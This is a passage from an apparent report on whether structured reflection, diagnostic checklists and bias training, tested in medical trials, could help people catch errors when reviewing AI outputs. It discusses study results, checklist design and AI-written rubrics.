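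Calibration did not clearly improve. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 15 points in the reflection group and 20 in the puzzle group, a difference that could be due to chance. On the six hardest photographs, both groups were overconfident by more than 30 points. Reflection may therefore improve a reviewer's answers a little without helping the reviewer judge which cases to pass to a specialist.

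### A null result in medical students

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) randomly divided 186 fourth- and fifth-year students in Ireland into three groups and gave them four cases. One group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other two filled in a reflection table, which had room for two alternatives in one group and six in the other.

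| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Reflection, two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Reflection, six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The students who reflected kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. They corrected a wrong diagnosis 30 times and replaced a right one with a wrong one 40 times. Students given space for six alternatives did no better than those given space for two, and they listed only three on average.

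The last column of the table shows that in about three cases in ten, students who reflected listed the right diagnosis but chose a different one. Some probably listed it by luck, since a longer list is more likely to include the correct disease. Even so, students often failed to recognise the right diagnosis after thinking of it.

### Why the trials disagree

The Rotterdam students did worse on complex cases when they reflected, which fits the usual explanation that students know too little to benefit. But the Brazilian students did benefit, and Mamede and Schmidt cite another experiment in which reflection improved fourth-year students' performance in practical examinations. They explain that difficulty depends on the person. For reflection to help, a case has to be hard enough that the person's first answer is wrong, but easy enough that they can work out the right one.

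This is plausible, but it can explain almost any result unless researchers say in advance which cases fall within that range. Accuracy on the first answer does not identify those cases. The Irish students started at about 47%, the Brazilian reflection group started at 46%, and the Rotterdam residents scored 43% when they answered quickly, yet only the Irish students did not improve.

Lambe and colleagues note that their cases were hard but not structurally complex, because no patient had a second disease. They also suspect that students reason analytically from the start. These students had up to 15 minutes per case and were not rushed on to a word puzzle, so their "first impressions" may already have involved some reflection. That would also help explain the benefit in Rotterdam, where reflection was compared with hurried answers.

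Mamede and Schmidt attribute other disappointing results to weaker versions of the procedure. In Ilgen's second experiment, they argue, participants listed their candidate diagnoses before looking for evidence, so the evidence was unlikely to lead them to new ones. The physicians in *Think Twice* did not have to name alternatives and spent about two minutes reflecting, compared with five to seven in earlier trials that found larger gains. Neither explanation fits the Irish trial well, because its students started from a single diagnosis, had to name alternatives and had plenty of time. Lambe and colleagues' outline of the method has no "expected but absent" step, but the dermatology trial found a gain without it.

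It may also matter who ran the trials. Mamede or Schmidt led four of the five earlier trials in which, according to Lambe and colleagues, reflection succeeded. Systematic reviews still list reflection among the few remedies that work. But an independent replication with residents, complex cases and a comparison group that takes an unhurried second look would be more informative than another trial comparing reflection with rushed first impressions.

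### Reactivating what the reviewer knows

Mamede and Schmidt tentatively suggest that reflection works by reactivating knowledge the person already has. Doctors remember diseases as "illness scripts", typical pictures of a disease and its signs. A striking detail brings one script to mind and leads to a quick diagnosis. When the doctor rereads the case with another disease in mind, findings that seemed unimportant become meaningful. In one experiment they cite, students who had reflected on cases of jaundice later recalled more correct facts about the diseases that cause it than students who had only listed possible diagnoses.

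If this is right, reflection should help a reviewer who knows the subject but has been distracted by a fluent answer, or who has information that the AI lacks. It should do little for a reviewer who knows less than the AI, and may do harm. Such a reviewer resembles the Rotterdam students with complex cases, or the Irish students. The Irish students changed roughly one in five of their correct first diagnoses to wrong ones, and corrected one in eight of their wrong ones. At those rates, a reviewer who reflected on 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time would change about 170 correct answers to wrong ones and correct about 13 wrong ones. Like the earlier estimate for second looks, this is only an illustration.

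A reviewer with little expertise can still do part of the exercise. They can check whether the evidence an AI cites is in the file and whether the AI describes it accurately, since this takes more patience than knowledge.

### Reflection in AI review

Few studies have directly tested structured reflection with people reviewing AI answers, and no published trial appears to have used Mamede and Schmidt's full procedure. The closest result comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, cited in *First Impressions* (2026), in which explainable AI with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. *First Impressions* describes the explanations and the reflection as a single intervention, so the experiment is weak evidence for reflection by itself.

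*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. Structured reflection is the first kind. People may need a form that requires them to consider the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). These correlations are modest and do not establish a cause, but they suggest that people who rely heavily on an AI, and so most need to check the evidence, are the least inclined to do so.

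The AI could also fill in the "against" column. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that when a user's trust is high, the AI should give reasons why its prediction might be wrong. It cites earlier experiments in which such counter-explanations reduced overreliance compared with ordinary supporting explanations. Counter-explanations could help a reviewer who knows too little to produce objections, though the reviewer would depend on the same system for both the answer and the objections.

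Structured reflection may suit AI review better than clinical medicine in one respect. The trials used written cases or images that contained everything needed for a diagnosis, while a doctor in a clinic has to collect the findings first. A reviewer with a complete claim file is in much the same position as the trial participants.

Time is a bigger obstacle, since reflecting for six minutes on each of 100 AI outputs would take ten hours. In an editorial on the availability-bias trial, quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), the physicians Stephen Pauker and John Wong argued that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical" and that nobody had shown how to tell when a mental shortcut has become a harmful bias. The dermatology students' results suggest that a reviewer's own confidence is a poor guide to which outputs need reflection.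 The AI's confidence may be a better guide if it tends to be low when the AI is wrong.

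## Checklists of questions and checklists of possible answers

A checklist takes a minute or two per case, far less than structured reflection, so a reviewer could use one more often. Checklists also have a strong record outside diagnosis. In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) write that pilots adopted them after a Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot had forgotten to release the elevator locks. They also cite an international project in which surgical deaths fell by half after operating rooms introduced a 19-item list. They argue that doctors should try checklists in diagnosis too.

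The comparison between pilots' and doctors' checklists has a weakness. A pilot who reads "release the elevator locks" knows exactly what to do and can see whether the locks are off, but a doctor who has missed a disease cannot discover this by asking herself whether she was thorough, because she will probably think she was.

### Two kinds of list

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) divides diagnostic checklists into two kinds. A process checklist consists of general questions about one's reasoning and is the same for every case. A content checklist consists of facts, features or candidate answers specific to the problem. The table gives a short example of each, a process checklist called SLOW and a content checklist for reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

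| Process checklist: SLOW | Content checklist: reading an ECG |
|---|---|
| **S**ure? Why? | Calculate the heart rate |
| **L**ook at the data: what is missing, and does it fit together? | Scan the whole strip to confirm the rhythm |
| **O**pposite: what if the reverse is true? | Consider whether each heart chamber is enlarged |
| **W**orst case: what else might it be? | Look for signs of poor blood supply |
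| | Check the three standard time intervals |

Other content checklists contain possible answers. Ely and his co-authors listed diagnoses for 46 common complaints, such as chest pain and dizziness, and highlighted the diseases that doctors often miss or must not miss.

The two kinds of checklist reflect the dispute over whether bias or missing knowledge causes more diagnostic errors. A process checklist can help only people who have the knowledge they need but are failing to use it. A content checklist can also supply knowledge that people have forgotten or never had.

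### Questions about one's own reasoning

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested SLOW in an online randomised trial with doctors and medical students. Participants solved ten short cases, each designed to provoke a particular bias. The SLOW group had to complete an on-screen checklist after each case before continuing, while the control group solved the same cases without the checklist.

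The SLOW group solved 2.8 cases on average and the control group 3.1 (P = 0.49). If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The SLOW group took 1,472 seconds in total and the control group 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds per case that could also be due to chance. The tool therefore did not measurably slow people down, although it was designed to. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants clicked through the questions to reach the next case.

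Heavy dropout seriously weakened the trial. About 300 people began it, but only 76 gave enough usable answers, and most of those excluded had quit after one or two questions. The researchers had calculated that they needed about 168 people to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, or one more case solved in ten. A trial this small can easily miss a modest benefit, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 fewer cases solved to 0.45 more, so a gain of one case in ten looks unlikely. The dropout is harder to allow for, because those who finished may have been unusually patient, and the people who quit the version with the tool may have differed from those who quit the plain version.

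Users nevertheless liked SLOW. O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 doctors and students in Edinburgh, who talked through the cases aloud, most of them using the tool. Participants felt it slowed them down and made them more thoughtful. Many went back to the beginning and reconsidered what kind of problem they were facing, and some who had the diagnosis wrong made safer plans. The trial counted only correct answers, so it would have missed these safer plans. But someone explaining their reasoning to a researcher is already thinking more carefully than someone alone at a screen, so we can't tell from the interviews how much the tool added.

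Another process checklist has a similar record. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, taught a mnemonic to a non-randomised group of final-year medical students, then tested all 88 students in the study two weeks later. Students with the checklist scored higher in the first half of the test but not in the second, where their median was 9.58 against 9.81 for the others. The researchers concluded that the time and effort of using the checklist had offset its benefit. Yet in *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, users praised it as simple, and one doctor found it "very helpful" for ruling out dangerous causes of vague complaints. An organisation that judges a review checklist only by its reviewers' opinions could easily keep using one that doesn't improve their decisions.

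### Lists of possible diagnoses

Ely and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had rigorously evaluated their lists. They offered an encouraging anecdote about a 90-year-old woman with lung disease who was still short of breath after treatment. The list for breathlessness prompted her doctors to order a blood test, which led them to find clots in her lungs. They warned that many other uses of the lists had changed nothing, and that many had led to further tests with negative results.

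Ely and a colleague then ran a trial at the University of Iowa with real patients, which is rare in this research. They randomly assigned 14 physicians, who saw 100 patients in an emergency department and a same-day clinic, to usual care or to checklists. After examining a patient, each physician in the checklist group gave a diagnosis and then read aloud a card listing an average of 22 possible causes of the patient's main symptom, usually with the patient listening. This took about 80 seconds. A month later, the investigators used medical records and phone calls to find out which diagnoses were wrong.

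The average error rate was 11.2% for physicians with checklists and 17.8% for those without (P = 0.46). The study recorded only 17 errors, and the investigators estimated that a proper test would need 230 patients in each group. Physicians with checklists considered 6.5 possible diagnoses per patient, against 3.4 for the others. But reading a checklist led to only one corrected diagnosis, when a physician realised that medication, not kidney failure, had caused a patient's swollen legs. No physician abandoned a correct diagnosis.

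One correction among 53 patients can account for only about two percentage points of the difference in error rates. The rest may be due to chance, or the physicians may have thought harder because they knew they would have to read out a list. Among the five emergency physicians, the difference was much larger (19.1% versus 45.0%) and statistically significant. But the investigators looked at this subgroup only after seeing the data, and the comparison was between three physicians and two.

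A list of answers can also omit the right one. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested the effect of this with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. The students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests. Some received a list of 17 diagnoses that included the right one for three patients and omitted it for the other three. The researchers warned them that the list might be incomplete.

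| | Final diagnosis correct | Average confidence, out of 100 | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

The list greatly improved accuracy when it contained the right diagnosis. When it did not, accuracy was slightly lower than without a list, but that difference could be due to chance. Confidence rose in both cases. Students who were only told to write down and rank their own alternatives got 53% right, which was not significantly more than students who had no help.

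These figures allow a rough estimate of how complete a list has to be. If *p* is the share of cases in which the list contains the right diagnosis, average accuracy with the list is 0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*), which equals the 0.49 scored without a list when *p* is about 0.19. A list that contains the right diagnosis one time in five would therefore roughly break even, and a more complete one should help on average. But when the list omits the right diagnosis, people are at least as likely to be wrong as without a list, and they are more confident. The estimate is also based on students and textbook-like cases, and more experienced people may gain less because they would think of most of the listed diagnoses anyway. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, found no significant benefit from such lists among 36 senior trainees in jaw and facial surgery, although that trial was also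 small.

### The two kinds compared

AHRQ describes two experiments that directly compared process and content checklists. In the first, Shimizu and colleagues gave 188 medical students in Japan five written cases. The students made quick diagnoses, revised them after reading one checklist, and revised them again after reading the other. The process checklist was Ely and colleagues' general checklist, with questions such as "Was I comprehensive?", and the content checklist listed possible diagnoses.

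The content checklist improved students' scores significantly whether they read it before or after the process checklist, which added little in either order. Students who read the process checklist first went from 60% correct to 62%, then to 67% after the content checklist. Those who read the content checklist first went from 53% to 59%, then to 60% after the process checklist. But no students reviewed the cases again without a checklist, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. The researchers also assigned students to the two groups by university, not at random.

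The benefit came from the three hard cases. On the two easy ones, accuracy fell when students used the lists. Two cases are weak evidence, but someone reading a long list of rarer diseases could plausibly abandon an obvious, correct answer. This matters for AI review because most of a good system's answers are right. AHRQ adds that doctors often find it hard to tell a simple case from a difficult one, so they cannot easily use the list only when it would help.

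The second comparison came after a series of encouraging experiments by Matthew Sibbald, a cardiologist in Canada. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013) gave difficult ECGs to 15 cardiology fellows, specialists in training with at least eight years' experience of reading them. The fellows first interpreted 12 tracings, then checked six of them without help and the other six with the five-item list shown earlier. They corrected a net 26 of 134 errors (0.29 per tracing) with the list, compared with 3 of 148 (0.03 per tracing) without it. With the list, 19 interpretations improved and four got worse, compared with eight and seven without it. The list therefore helped the fellows tell which interpretations to change, while rechecking alone did not.

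Checklists also helped in other early studies. In *Finding and fixing mistakes*, Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer tested 44 clinicians, from novices to experts, and AHRQ reports that the ECG checklist again reduced errors. AHRQ also lists the heart-simulator checklist mentioned earlier, which raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%. Another checklist it lists, for chest X-rays, raised the share of abnormalities that medical students detected from 41.9% to 50.1%.

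*Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) tested the ECG checklist in a larger experiment and did not replicate the benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 61 trainees in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands to three groups. After interpreting each of 20 ECGs, one group checked its answer with the content checklist, another with a process checklist about biases, and a third with only a general instruction to check carefully. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants changed only 97 of 1,220 interpretations, and these contained 1.87 errors on average before the change and 1.86 after it. Half of the ECGs came with patient histories designed to induce a bias. These histories caused more errors, but the process checklist did not reduce them.

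This is a failure to replicate, since the team used the same content checklist for the same kind of task. Sibbald and colleagues suggest that the earlier ECGs were harder and left more errors to correct. That explanation fits the experienced trainees, who made 0.60 errors per tracing compared with 1.58 for the fellows in 2013, but not the novices, who made 1.52 and so had about as much room to improve as the fellows. The novices' errors fell only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance. Their mistakes may have come from gaps in knowledge that a five-line reminder cannot fill.

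The design of the first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. All the fellows checked first without the list and then with it, so practice may have contributed to the gain. The statistical test also treated every interpretation as independent, although each fellow supplied several, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The later experiment avoided the order problem by comparing separate groups, but with about 20 people in each, it could have missed a modest benefit.

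Effort may also have differed between the two experiments. The fellows in 2013 spent an average of 63 seconds checking a tracing with the list. In 2019, across all three groups, experienced trainees spent 11 seconds on the check and novices 31. Eleven seconds is too short to work through five features of an ECG properly. As with SLOW, the second experiment may mainly show what happens when people have a checklist and barely use it, which is a realistic test of how a busy reviewer would behave.

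A later experiment in Rotterdam was inconclusive. Forty-two trainee general practitioners interpreted nine ECGs, then interpreted the same ones a week later with either a process or a content checklist. Their average score rose from 0.55 to just over 0.6 with both kinds, but the increase was not statistically significant and may reflect practice. Scores on normal ECGs did not fall, so there was no sign that checklists make people see disease where there is none.

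Content checklists have the better record overall, as AHRQ concludes, but their advantage is small and unreliable. They seem most likely to help when the case is hard, the list includes the right answer, and the person works through it.

### Checklists for reviewing AI

For the flooded-kitchen claim in the earlier example, a process checklist might contain the SLOW questions, which would suit any other claim equally well. A content checklist for water damage would list possible causes, such as a slow leak, a burst joint, a failed appliance hose or rain through the roof, and the evidence that distinguishes them, such as mould, water bills and plumbers' invoices. A reviewer who had accepted the AI's account of a slow leak could easily answer "Sure?" with a yes. The entry "burst joint: look for a plumber's invoice" would prompt her to look for the document that contradicts the AI's account.

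*An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested a checklist with people using AI. Fourteen radiographers interpreted five sets of bone and joint X-rays, with a heat map showing which areas the AI had focused on. They then interpreted the same five sets again with a checklist, which mostly listed things to look for in the image but also had a section on the AI. Eleven radiographers scored the same both times and three got worse, so the total fell from 51 correct diagnoses out of 70 to 47, a change that was not statistically significant. Nine of the 14 still rated the checklist as more useful than the AI.

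The researchers used only images that the AI had diagnosed correctly, so the experiment could not show whether a checklist helps people catch an AI's errors. The small decline suggests that a checklist might lead people to reject correct answers. The experiment was also a weak test of AI support, because the AI was right on only 57% of the full set of clinical images.

More recent evidence comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging AI outputs. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested how the number of general checks affects AI models that judge other models' answers. In one test, the judges had to pass answers faithful to a set of source passages and reject answers containing invented material. The last column of the table applies the formula for total accuracy to a system whose answers are sound 90% of the time.

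| Number of checks | Sound answers passed | Faulty answers caught | Total accuracy if 90% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 81% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 79% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% | 60% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% | 47% |

With ten checks, the judges caught seven more faulty answers in every hundred but rejected most of the sound ones. The checks ruled out even a light synthesis of several passages, which the human annotators had accepted. The pattern was weaker on a second dataset, made up of summaries. These figures may not apply to people, who may be more willing than a machine to overlook a criterion that makes no sense for a particular case. But a human reviewer who must confirm every item on a checklist before approving an answer faces a similar pressure to reject.

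Testing a checklist mainly on faulty answers would hide its tendency to reject good ones. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* includes a machine-drafted rubric that distinguished good answers from bad no better than chance, because it rejected almost every answer. On a test set with more than 80% flawed answers, it would still have scored higher than a rubric written by hand.

### Lists written by the AI

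Having the AI write a content checklist for every kind of case would save expert time. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the model that argued for an answer also gave some reviewers questions to research in order to check it. A model may leave out of such a list whatever it overlooked in its answer. If it missed the plumber's invoice when it assessed the claim, its list may not mention one either.

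The value of an AI-written list depends on how often it contains the right answer when the AI is wrong, and shared blind spots would make that less likely. Counting all cases can make the list look better than it is. The list will almost always include the AI's own answer, so if the AI is right 90% of the time, the list contains the right answer in at least 90% of cases, far above the 19% break-even point estimated from the Berlin experiment. But when the AI is right, the reviewer already has the right answer and needs no list. When the right answer is missing from the list, the Berlin results suggest that the reviewer will be more confident than without a list, but no more accurate.

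*RubricBench* (2026) compared AI-written lists with human-written ones. Two experienced evaluators judged which of two AI responses was better in 100 cases, using rubrics written either by people or by Google's Gemini model. They chose correctly 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61.0% with Gemini's, where guessing would give about 50%. Gemini scored 83.0% as a judge with the human-written rubrics and 54.0% with its own. There were only two evaluators, and the human-written rubrics came from the same benchmark as the correct answers, which may have favoured them. The experiment also measured the general quality of the lists and did not isolate the effect of blind spots shared between a list and an answer. Still, it shows that a poor list can badly mislead competent people who have to follow it.

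A list written by people would have gaps too. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested rubrics for medical AI by planting errors in answers. The rubrics worked best when a criterion directly addressed the altered fact. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they caught least well, even though clinicians agreed unanimously on some of them. Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but only for errors that someone had anticipated. An organisation could draw those criteria from a record of the AI's past mistakes, as Ely and colleagues used published data to mark the diagnoses that doctors commonly miss. It would have to update the list whenever the model changed, since a new model may make different mistakes.

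## Training people to recognise their own biases

Bias training tries to teach people to question their own reasoning without the written prompts that process checklists such as SLOW put on a card or screen. A typical course explains what anchoring or availability bias is, shows cases in which it misled someone, and teaches a cognitive forcing strategy, which is a habit of stopping to check for a known reasoning error. Hartigan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who finds one fracture on a hand X-ray and makes herself look for a second.

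A cognitive forcing *function* is a step built into the task at the moment of decision. For example, the hospital's software could prevent the doctor from filing the X-ray report until she had filled in a box about further fractures. That step would still apply if she had forgotten her training, whereas a forcing strategy depends on her remembering it. Chew, van Merriënboer and Durning (2016), in *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors*, point out that people absorbed in demanding work often forget to do what they intended, especially after interruptions. They recommend tying the check to a cue, in the form "if I have reached a first diagnosis, then I ask myself these questions".

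According to Hartigan and colleagues, to correct a bias a doctor has to know the common biases, detect one in her own thinking, decide to intervene, and apply the right remedy. If she completed each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, she would complete all four only 41% of the time.

### Bias or missing knowledge

Whether this training can work depends partly on why people make mistakes. The physician Croskerry (2013) considers debiasing an essential skill for sound clinical reasoning. He and others hold that most diagnostic errors come from bias. In their view, the doctor usually knows enough to reach the right diagnosis, but a mental shortcut misleads her, and she can learn to catch the error. Geoffrey Norman, who led the trial of instructions to be careful, and others hold that most errors come from missing knowledge, so the way to reduce them is to teach more medicine.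 The two camps overlap, and Mamede has written papers with both men.

The bias view draws much of its support from the study of 100 errors by Graber, Franklin and Gordon. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, note that the study attributed only about 3% of errors to knowledge deficits, but they doubt that such a review can separate these from bias. For example, the study classed a wrong diagnosis of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as faulty reasoning. The patient's high white-cell count was stable and came from a bone marrow disorder. The doctor had given the count too much weight, but the review could not establish whether this was because she was biased or because she knew of the disorder but not that it could look like this.

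Specialists in diagnostic error also disagree about which biases a case shows. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016) asked 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine to read how a doctor had worked through each of eight ambiguous cases, then pick the biases they saw from a list. Their agreement on individual biases, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

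In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, half of the cases ended in a way that implied the diagnosis was right, and half in a way that implied it was wrong. Physicians named an average of 1.75 biases per case after a good outcome and 3.45 after a bad one. They apparently judged the reasoning partly by its result, and this hindsight problem also weakens the count from the 100 errors.

Agreement might have been better on textbook examples, since these cases were deliberately ambiguous. Still, it is a lot to expect bias training to enable a busy doctor to spot, in her own thinking, biases that specialists could not agree on with the case in front of them. She also has to spot them before she knows the outcome, when biases seem harder to see.

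This mainly shows that looking back at mistakes won't settle whether most of them come from bias or missing knowledge. It doesn't show that biases don't exist or that missing knowledge causes most errors. Teaching materials nevertheless often treat the question as settled. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for first-year residents, Ginsburg (2025) attributes medical errors largely to errors of cognition rather than lack of knowledge, and *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* takes the same position. A better test is to teach people about biases, or about the subject, and see whether they make fewer mistakes.

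### Courses on bias

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues ran such a test with 191 final-year medical students in Canada (*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, 2014). During a four-week placement in emergency medicine, 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar on availability bias and search satisficing (stopping once one problem is found). They learned to monitor their thinking, practised on cases and got feedback. The other 46 had 90 minutes for private study instead.

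More than three weeks later, the researchers hid six test cases in the students' 48-question exam. Two cases had a second diagnosis that was easy to miss, such as a dislocated finger joint beside a broken bone in the hand. Two others looked similar to these but had only one diagnosis, to catch students who had learned to search too much. In the last two, a common disease was the tempting answer and an uncommon one was correct.

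| | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Found the right one, among those who searched | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant (for finding the second diagnosis, P = 0.13). Students in both groups named a second diagnosis at least as often when there was none as when there was one (third row). They were therefore willing to keep looking, but they lacked the ability to tell a real second finding from an imaginary one, which a seminar on bias does not teach.

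The trial was weak, though. With 46 students in the comparison group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The researchers assigned whole placement groups in sequence, without randomising, so the two groups came largely from different class years. They also acknowledge that one seminar may not change a habit for three weeks, although in their earlier pilot they found no effect even when they tested students immediately. Like Lambe and colleagues, they suspect that students already reason slowly. If so, experienced doctors, who rely more on shortcuts, might benefit more from the training.

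Trials with more experienced people have had mixed results. Hartigan and colleagues describe a workshop by Smith and Slack in which family medicine residents learned about biases, then applied the lessons to their own patients with help from trained teachers. The residents became no better at recognising when they were at risk of bias. A longer curriculum by Reilly improved internal medicine residents' knowledge and recognition of biases, but the researchers did not examine whether they made fewer errors with patients.

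The best result in medicine comes from Jenkins's randomised trial with mental health professionals on diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. Those trained in cognitive errors and ways to counter them diagnosed written cases more accurately than those without the training. However, the cases all concerned one diagnostic problem, and Jenkins had designed them to provoke particular errors, so they suited the training well. The trial doesn't show whether the professionals would recognise cases likely to provoke the same errors among ordinary patients, most of whose cases would not.

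*Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022), a systematic review, gives a more favourable impression than these trials. It covers 17 studies of various remedies. Diagnostic accuracy improved in eight of them and did not improve in five. Tung and Melchiorre count six successes among the eight studies that taught people about biases, but those eight include two reports by Jenkins and a colleague, Reilly's curriculum, and an experiment by Mamede's team that taught residents about diseases. None of the 17 studies examined decisions in real clinical work or followed people for long.

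### Teaching the differences between similar diseases

*'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) is the clearest trial of the rival remedy, teaching people to tell similar diseases apart. The participants were 91 second-year residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil. They first diagnosed practice cases, either of diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or of diseases that cause jaundice. They then compared the possible diagnoses, worked out which findings distinguish them, and received feedback. The researchers taught them nothing about bias.

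A week later, the researchers tried to induce availability bias by exposing each resident to either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. All the residents then diagnosed three cases that resembled each disease but had other causes. The table gives average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Had studied these diseases | Had studied the other set |
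|---|---|---|
| Cases resembling the disease used to induce bias | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cases resembling the other disease | 0.36 | 0.41 |

On the cases where bias was likely, residents who had practised comparing the relevant diseases scored 0.16 higher (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27) than residents who had compared other diseases. All of the residents had practised comparing diagnoses, so a general habit of careful comparison cannot easily explain the difference.

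On the cases in the second row, the extra study made no significant difference, though it should have helped if missing knowledge were the whole problem. The bias was evidently real, and what the residents had learned helped them mainly by protecting them from it. This suggests that the two camps are describing different parts of the same error, in which a misleading memory brings the wrong answer to mind and the doctor lacks the specific knowledge to reject it.

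Mamede's other experiment supports the same conclusion. Sixty-two residents in Rotterdam diagnosed eight cases, four of which were designed to induce availability bias. The residents then took a rapid test of whether they knew the findings that distinguish each disease from similar ones. Those in the upper half on this test gave the tempting wrong diagnosis in an average of 0.35 of the four cases, compared with 0.97 for those in the lower half. Both groups spent about 80 seconds on each of these cases, so slower thinking does not explain the difference. The researchers did not control how much the residents knew, so they could show only that knowledge predicted resistance to bias, not that it caused it. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in years of practice, which makes general experience a less likely explanation.

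This kind of teaching takes a lot of work, because lessons about jaundice don't help doctors diagnose chest pain. It also leaves many errors. Even the residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored only 0.40 on the cases designed to mislead them.

### Games and videos outside medicine

The strongest evidence for bias training comes from experiments in which people needed little specialist knowledge. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a 30-minute video and a roughly hour-long computer game. A US intelligence agency funded the research. One experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases. A second covered judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, assuming that other people think as one does, and anchoring.

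The video defined each bias, gave examples and suggested countermeasures, such as considering other explanations. The games led players to commit the biases before explaining them. In one, the player looked for a missing neighbour caught up in a fraud and made decisions on limited evidence. After each level, experts explained the biases, and the player learned how biased each decision had been, then practised on new problems with immediate feedback.

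The games reduced bias on tests by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. People also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not covered. But people who have just learned about a bias may recognise a test of it, and showing less bias on a test does not guarantee better decisions at work.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) therefore tested people who did not know that anyone was measuring their bias. Graduate business students in Paris played the missing-neighbour game, which their school offered as free training in decision-making. In a separate course, with a different teacher, they solved a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had to decide whether a racing team should race or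 withdraw because its engine might fail. A graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed looked inconclusive by itself. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that failure was nearly certain in that day's cold weather.

Of the 108 students who solved the case before any training, 72% wrongly chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had already played the game. According to the abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the raw figures give a difference of 13 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 19%. The benefit was not significantly smaller for students trained six or seven weeks earlier than for those trained at most 11 days earlier.

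Students chose their own training dates, so the keener ones may have trained first. The trained group did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades. It was larger, at 48% against 73%, among the 94 students who trained within three days of the case, who should have differed less in keenness. Random assignment would have been more convincing, but self-selection does not look like the main explanation.

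This is much better evidence than most bias courses have, and it need not conflict with Sherbino's null result. The two courses were about equally long, but the business students needed no knowledge of engines. They only had to look for the evidence against the tempting answer, all of which was in the second graph. Sherbino's students looked for a second diagnosis but often could not recognise one. The game also gave each player personal feedback, while the medical students got theirs as a group.

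A reviewer of AI outputs could be in either position. The woman reviewing the flooded-kitchen claim resembles the business students, because the plumber's invoice is in the file and she will find it if she looks. If the AI were instead wrong about how pipes corrode, and she knew nothing about corrosion, looking harder would not help her. The tempting answer was always wrong in Sellier's case, as in those of Arzy and colleagues, so the experiment could not show whether trained people also reject more right answers.

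### Training people who review AI

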